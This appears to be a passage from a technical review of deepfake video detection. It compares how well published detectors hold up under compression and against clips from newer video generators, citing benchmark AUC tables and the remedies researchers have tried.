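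To test compression, the real and generated clips were encoded in the same way with H.264, and the detector was not retrained. FakeParts, the other collection in the table, includes clips in which AI has altered only part of a real scene. Average precision is precision averaged over all thresholds, and it falls quickly if real clips receive some of the highest scores.

| H.264 setting | HRFVideo, AUC | HRFVideo, average precision | FakeParts, AUC |
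|---|---|---|---|
| No added compression | 0.945 | 0.835 | 0.974 |
| CRF 18 | 0.941 | 0.816 | 0.969 |
| CRF 23 | 0.935 | 0.802 | 0.971 |
| CRF 28 | 0.928 | 0.787 | 0.970 |

The AUC on HRFVideo fell by less than two points out of 100, but average precision fell by almost five. The drop in average precision would matter more to a platform that reviews only the highest-scoring clips. For StepVideo, the hardest generator to detect, average precision was 0.64 without added compression and 0.61 at a CRF of 28.

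Shrinking the frames and enlarging them again made little difference, and doing this after JPEG compression even raised the AUC on HRFVideo to 0.959. The detector therefore seems to depend less on the finest detail than a network trained on raw face crops does. It also samples its nine frames half a second apart, so it does not use changes between consecutive video frames.

These settings are much milder than c40. A QP of 28 corresponds to a step size of about 16, a quarter of the step size at QP 40. The fake and real clips for FakeParts also came from different collections, and some differences between those collections could remain even after the same encoding. Jiang and colleagues' detector takes about 0.12 seconds per clip on a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough to try on real uploads as well.

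## Detection of fakes from new generators

A detector can fail even on a high-quality copy of a video if it wasn't trained on fakes made with the same software. Newer face swaps still contain a pasted region beside a genuine background, whereas generated video may contain neither. Detectors trained on FaceForensics++ now detect newer face swaps fairly well but do much worse on generated video.

### From older face swaps to newer ones

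In early tests, detectors trained on FaceForensics++, including the recurrent networks LRNet and CLRNet, did little better than guessing on Celeb-DF. Passos and colleagues describe a test by Khodabakhsh in which Xception and four other CNNs also did badly on images from 150 newly collected YouTube videos of forged faces.

Later detectors have closed most of that gap. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) lists AUCs from 0.82 to 0.97 on Celeb-DF for ten detectors trained only on FaceForensics++. One reason is that many researchers now train detectors on artificial fakes that imitate common forgery marks. For example, a program can slightly alter a copy of a real face and blend it back into the same frame. The seam is then one of the few differences from the real picture, so the detector learns to recognise pasting in general instead of the output of one tool.

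Newer collections contain many more kinds of fake. *Celeb-DF++*, by Li and colleagues, uses the same 590 real videos as Celeb-DF but has 53,196 fakes from 22 methods. Eight of the methods swap faces, seven transfer expressions and seven animate a face from a soundtrack. The DF40 collection covers 40 methods, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, on Celeb-DF++, the successor to Celeb-DF. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. DFD-FCG, which adapts CLIP to examine parts of the face over time, scored 0.943, almost the same as its published 0.950 on Celeb-DF. Effort, another detector built on CLIP, scored 0.787, compared with a published 0.956 on Celeb-DF. Different teams ran the Celeb-DF and Celeb-DF++ tests, so the comparison is approximate, but a good result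 on Celeb-DF evidently doesn't guarantee one on Celeb-DF++.

Fakes from newer methods aren't always harder for people to spot. In the same study, volunteers recognised 94% of the fakes made with LivePortrait, a reenactment method from 2024 (52 answers), but only 48% of the original Celeb-DF face swaps (84 answers).

### Suspicious videos from 2024

The collections above contain only fakes made with methods that their creators chose. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead contains 45 hours of video that people flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or through the free checking service TrueMedia.org. Some of the videos have swapped faces or altered lips, and others appear to be wholly generated.

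Three published detectors were tested, then each was fine-tuned on 60% of the collection and tested on the rest. GenConViT combines convolutional and Transformer networks. FTCN is a 3D CNN whose filters cover a single pixel within each frame, which forces it to learn from changes over time. Styleflow tracks how a description of the face's style varies through the video.

| Detector | AUC on the test sets in its own paper | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after fine-tuning |
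|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Best commercial detector | – | 0.79 | – |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% on average, but the average calculated from their table is about 41%. Two of the three detectors did no better than guessing.

New generators are only part of the explanation. People often submitted videos that they couldn't judge themselves, so the real clips are also unusually difficult. Many clips had passed through social networks, and some show several faces but only one is fake.

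The detectors GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from a diffusion model than on other videos. Fine-tuning reduced this gap to 5%, but the gap for videos with changes outside the face, such as an altered object, grew from 17% to 35%.

The best commercial detector was 78% accurate and the fine-tuned GenConViT 75%. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from their training data. They estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, but they base this on how often their labellers agreed, not on a separate test.

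### Image detectors on generated video

Researchers began studying fake videos that show no faces before the current generators existed. *Detection of GAN-synthesized street videos* (Alamayreh and Barni, 2021) presented a detector for artificial driving scenes, which face-based tools can't analyse. The detector scored single frames and worked very well on videos from one generator, even after compression.

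*Beyond Deepfake Images* (Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 11 detectors of AI-generated pictures also work on frames from generated videos. The detectors had AUCs of 0.89 to 0.996 on pictures, but their average AUCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.70 on clips from four video generators.

Compression seemed a likely reason for the picture detectors' poor results on generated videos. Vahdati and colleagues retrained eight of the networks on pictures compressed with H.264, but this raised the average AUC by only about 0.05. The training pictures did not quite match the videos, though, since their CRFs went up to only 20 and the videos had a CRF of 23. Training the same kinds of network on frames from generated videos, also compressed at a CRF of 23, gave stronger evidence. The average AUCs were then between 0.93 and 0.98, so compression had not destroyed the traces, and the picture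 detectors had failed because they had learned different traces from those in generated videos.

To make the traces visible, Vahdati and colleagues removed the noise from each frame with a denoising program and subtracted the result from the original, which leaves mostly noise. They then averaged these differences over many frames from the same generator:

*y* = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*ₖ − φ(*x*ₖ))

where *x*ₖ is a frame, φ the denoising program and *N* the number of frames. Averaging suppresses everything that varies from frame to frame. If the random part has a strength of five brightness levels, averaging 1,000 independent frames reduces it to about 0.16, so a fixed pattern of half a level stands out.

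A Fourier transform of the average shows regular patterns as bright points. Image generators typically left grids or evenly spaced points, which come from the step that enlarges a small internal image to full size. The patterns from video generators looked different from these and from one another.

That variety makes videos from new generators hard to detect. The best network, an image-forensics CNN called MISLnet, had an AUC of about 0.99 on videos from generators in its training data. When Vahdati and colleagues left one of the four generators out of training, the AUC on that generator's videos was between 0.67 and 0.77. They also tested the detector on three newer generators, before and after updating it with less than a minute of video from each.

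| New generator | AUC before the update | AUC after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 0.530 | 0.982 |
| Pika | 0.620 | 0.989 |
| VideoCrafter 2 | 0.939 | 0.996 |

VideoCrafter 2 videos were easy to detect from the start because the training data included videos from the similar VideoCrafter 1. The improvement on Sora is impressive, though the test had only 38 Sora videos. Clips from one service can also share an encoder and a format, so the detector may have improved partly by learning those rather than traces of the generator. Vahdati and colleagues did not report whether the updated detector could still detect videos from the older generators.

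### Face detectors on generated people

Leotta and colleagues tested detectors built for face swaps on videos of generated people. They wrote descriptions of 1,363 real videos, 1,000 of them from FaceForensics++, and used these as prompts for eight openly released generators. Seven also generated clips from a still frame of each real video. This produced 20,445 clips, each with a real counterpart showing a similar scene.

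The first three columns of results below are for detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The last two are for the same detectors after fine-tuning on generated clips. All the figures are AUCs.

| Detector | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | Generated clips | Generated clips, fine-tuned | FaceForensics++, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 0.996 | 0.950 | 0.866 | 0.928 | 0.994 |
| GenD | 0.990 | 0.960 | 0.824 | 0.806 | 0.982 |
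| UCF | 0.995 | 0.824 | 0.754 | 0.968 | 0.926 |
| Effort | 0.981 | 0.956 | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.924 |
| AltFreezing | 0.986 | 0.895 | 0.561 | 0.991 | 0.655 |
| FTCN | 0.997 | 0.869 | 0.448 | 0.984 | 0.571 |

Every detector in the table had a larger drop in score on generated clips than on Celeb-DF. Across all 12 face detectors in the study, scores fell by an average of 0.27 from FaceForensics++ to generated clips. The real videos came from the same collection in both tests, so unfamiliar real footage can't explain the drop. AltFreezing and FTCN, which focus on changes over time, had the largest drops. They had apparently learned to detect the unsteadiness of a face pasted in frame by frame, which a video generator doesn't produce.

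Three detectors designed for generated video did no better, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.59 on the same clips. Under heavy compression, at a CRF of 40, the average AUC of all 15 detectors fell to 0.45.

Shykula and colleagues tested detectors on video from more recent generators, including commercial ones. Their DF26 collection has 271 real clips of one person speaking and 2,420 generated clips of similar scenes. All the clips are five seconds long, silent and in the same resolution and codec. The nine detectors that had scored 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++ scored only 0.44 to 0.70 on DF26.

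The table shows AUCs for four of them on the commercial generators. For the last row, the team retrained GenD-PE on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5, an openly released generator, instead of on FaceForensics++.

| Detector | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.136 | 0.323 | 0.213 | 0.290 |
| DFD-FCG | 0.205 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.603 |
| PwTF-DVD | 0.345 | 0.604 | 0.267 | 0.716 |
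| GenD-PE | 0.665 | 0.710 | 0.766 | 0.883 |
| GenD-PE, retrained | 0.968 | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.931 |

Effort's AUC of 0.136 on Grok is much worse than guessing, which means it usually rated real clips as more suspicious than generated ones. The network may have learned to treat a sharp, consistent face as a sign of real video because the fakes in FaceForensics++ have blurred faces. Reversing the scores would improve the results on Grok but ruin them on face swaps, and nobody could know to reverse them without labelled examples.

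People also struggled with DF26. Volunteers correctly identified 76% of the real clips but only 53% of the generated ones. They called 25% of the clips LTX 2.3 made from a still frame fake, about the same as the 24% of real clips they called fake. Three of the detectors still had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on these LTX 2.3 clips, so they were using traces the volunteers couldn't see.

### Which cues carry over

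LAA-Net and FakeSTormer, two of the detectors that Leotta and colleagues tested, learn from blending masks, which record where a pasted face meets the rest of the frame. A generated clip has no such mask because software hasn't joined two pictures, so the team couldn't fine-tune either detector on generated video. LAA-Net's AUC fell from almost 1 on FaceForensics++ to 0.69 on generated clips, and to 0.47 when the real clips came from Celeb-DF.

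Landmark methods need a face that software can track, and generated videos now usually have one. Leotta and colleagues counted the frames in which a landmark program was at least 70% confident about all 68 points. The share was 93% for the real FaceForensics++ videos and 89% for their generated clips, but at most 51% for nine older collections of generated video. Detectors such as FAMM or LRNet could therefore measure the landmarks in the newer clips. However, they look for errors that arise when face-swapping software places a new face in each frame separately. Generators don't do this, so steady landmarks are no reason to trust a video. High confidence in single frames also doesn't show that the landmarks move naturally, and the study did not include a landmark-based detector.

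Traces left by the generator itself can be detected even in video without a face or a pasted region. They depend on the generator's architecture, so a detector trained on VideoCrafter 1 could recognise videos from VideoCrafter 2 but not from Sora. Generators that process latent frames in groups also leave a periodic pattern in the clip, but detection based on this pattern carries over only to models that group frames in a similar way.

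### Thirty-one generators

Ma and colleagues trained 22 detectors on clips from one generator, Open-Sora 2.0, and tested them on clips from all 31 generators in AIGVDBench. Twenty of the generators are openly released models, some of which appear more than once because the team used them for different tasks. The other 11 are mostly commercial systems. The table gives AUCs for a selection that includes the best and worst averages in each group.

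| Detector | Open models, average | Open models, lowest | Closed models, average | Closed models, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Effort | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| UnivFD | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| DeCoF | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| NPR | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| MViTv2 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Scores varied widely between generators, which the averages don't show. Nearly every detector scored close to 1 on Open-Sora itself, but the best score on Wan 2.1 was 0.83. Even ForgeLens, the best detector on open models, had scores ranging from 0.74 to 1. The hardest generator also differed between detectors. Effort had its lowest score on VideoCrafter's image-to-video clips, while ForgeLens scored 0.99 on them.

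Detection also varied with the type of generation. ForgeLens averaged 0.98 on videos made from a still picture, 0.90 on those made from text and 0.83 on those made by transforming another video. Ma and colleagues found the last type the hardest overall, which they expected because it starts from real footage.

Effort's score of 0.94 on closed models calls for some caution. Each clip from an open model has a real counterpart with similar content, but the closed-model clips came from demonstrations, users and other sources. Ma and colleagues suspect that the resulting mismatch in content between real and fake clips made the task easier for some detectors. They also point out that most of the closed-model clips were generated from text, the type of fake that Effort detects best.

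Better generators did not consistently produce harder tests or better training data. When Ma and colleagues trained three detectors on one generator at a time, which generator gave the best results on the others depended on the detector. A platform therefore can't assume that a detector trained on the most realistic generator available will detect fakes from the rest.

Ma and colleagues also asked 11 general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether the clips were real. The models' average accuracy on clips from open generators ranged from 33% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-VL2 had the best result on clips from closed generators, at 75%, but its accuracy on clips from open generators was only 52%.

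The benchmark leaves out Veo 3 and Sora 2. DF26 includes clips from Veo 3.1 but none from Sora 2.

### Amplifying the faintest detail

In *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification*, Cheng, Gui and Wang (2026) look for generator traces in the smallest differences in brightness. A computer stores each colour value of a pixel as eight binary digits. Their program keeps only the last three digits, which give a number from 0 to 7, and scales that number to the full range from 0 to 255.

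| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 173 | 174 | 175 | 176 |
| In binary | 10101101 | 10101110 | 10101111 | 10110000 |
| Last three digits as a number | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| After stretching | 182 | 219 | 255 | 0 |

Stretching produces large differences between values that would otherwise look identical to a viewer. The program then selects the patch of 16 by 16 pixels with the largest differences between neighbouring pixels. It takes the same patch from 16 frames, enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels and passes the sequence to I3D, a 3D CNN.

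On GenVidBench, this method was 92% accurate on generators it had not trained on, compared with 80% for the best earlier detector in the comparison. The test contains about four fakes for every real clip, so labelling every clip "fake" would also score about 80%, but the new method correctly recognised 91% of the real clips.

The method did less well on HardGVD, a set of 2,000 real and 2,000 generated clips that Cheng and colleagues built from subjects that detectors often get wrong. Its accuracy was 70%, and it flagged 37% of the real clips as fake. It detected 84% of clips from the newer generator WANX and 75% from LTX-Video, but those two tests included no real clips, so they don't measure the false alarm rate.

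Most of the generated clips the method missed on GenVidBench showed static people, objects or backgrounds containing text. In a static clip, the 16 copies of the patch are nearly alike, so the 3D CNN has little change to analyse. The Latent Advection Deficit, which measures change that movement can't explain, was also weakest on nearly still clips. The real clips the method wrongly flagged tended to be blurred or to have plain, textured backgrounds.

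Recompression is a serious problem for a method that depends on differences of one or two brightness levels. After H.264 compression at a CRF of 30, accuracy on GenVidBench fell to 74%, lower than a program would score by labeling everything "fake". The false-positive rate rose from 9% to 37%. At that rate, the method would produce far too many false alarms on a platform with few fakes, although Cheng and colleagues describe its robustness as strong. They acknowledge that results vary between training runs.

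### What the remedies achieve

Training on newer generators can improve detection substantially, depending on the generator. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on HunyuanVideo using only one of their three scene types, official statements, for which they had 71 real clips. The average AUC on the other two types rose from 0.76 to 0.82, with large gains on Grok and Veo and none on Kling. Retraining on Wan 2.2 instead barely changed the average (0.77), and retraining on LTX 2.3 lowered it to 0.72.

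Training on several generators looks more promising. Leotta and colleagues trained nine face detectors from scratch on clips from four generators and tested them on four others. Seven had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.99 on the new generators, but eight of the nine scored 0.65 or less on the older face collections.

Those two results may have a common cause. All the real training videos came from FaceForensics++, so a network could do well by recognising that footage and calling everything else fake. It would then mistake a face swap made from the same kind of footage for a real video. Testing the retrained detectors on real clips from another collection would show how much this contributed.

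Features from large pretrained models help when the training examples are suitable. UnivFD and Effort both use CLIP, but UnivFD leaves it unchanged, while Effort adjusts part of it during training. This adjustment raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.94 on AIGVDBench's closed models, but by less than 0.02 on open models. However, the version of Effort trained on FaceForensics++ scored lowest of all nine detectors on DF26. For still images, *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that simple detectors of this general kind come close to commercial ones on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

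More training data does not always improve detection. ForgeLens did better on AIGVDBench when Ma and colleagues trained it for longer on a small set than when they trained it for less time on a large one. With the longer training on the small set, its AUC was 0.92 rather than 0.90 on open models and 0.85 rather than 0.77 on closed ones.

*Seeing What Matters* instead trains its detector, WaveRep, on a single generator and steers it towards traces that many generators share. The paper reports excellent results on many other generators, including recent ones such as NOVA. WaveRep also kept its high scores when Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded their benchmarks. Together, these results are the best evidence that a detector can recognise fakes from generators it was not trained on.

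Updating MISLnet with a few examples from Sora raised its AUC on Sora from 0.53 to 0.98. This method works only after someone has identified the new generator and obtained clips from it, and it has to be repeated for each new generator that leaves different traces.

Updating a detector to catch new fakes can also make it worse at detecting older ones. Fine-tuning raised FTCN's AUC on generated people from 0.45 to 0.98 but lowered it on FaceForensics++ from nearly 1 to 0.57. Leotta and colleagues deliberately used no method to preserve performance on older fakes, so mixing some of these into the new training data might reduce the decline. DFD-FCG kept an AUC of 0.99 on FaceForensics++ but improved much less on generated video.

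A platform could instead keep the old detector, run a new one beside it, and flag a video if either detector does. The pair would still find face swaps but would raise more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of real videos and their mistakes are independent, the pair will wrongly flag 9.75%. To get back to 5%, the platform would have to set each detector to wrongly flag only about 2.5%, and each would then miss more fakes.
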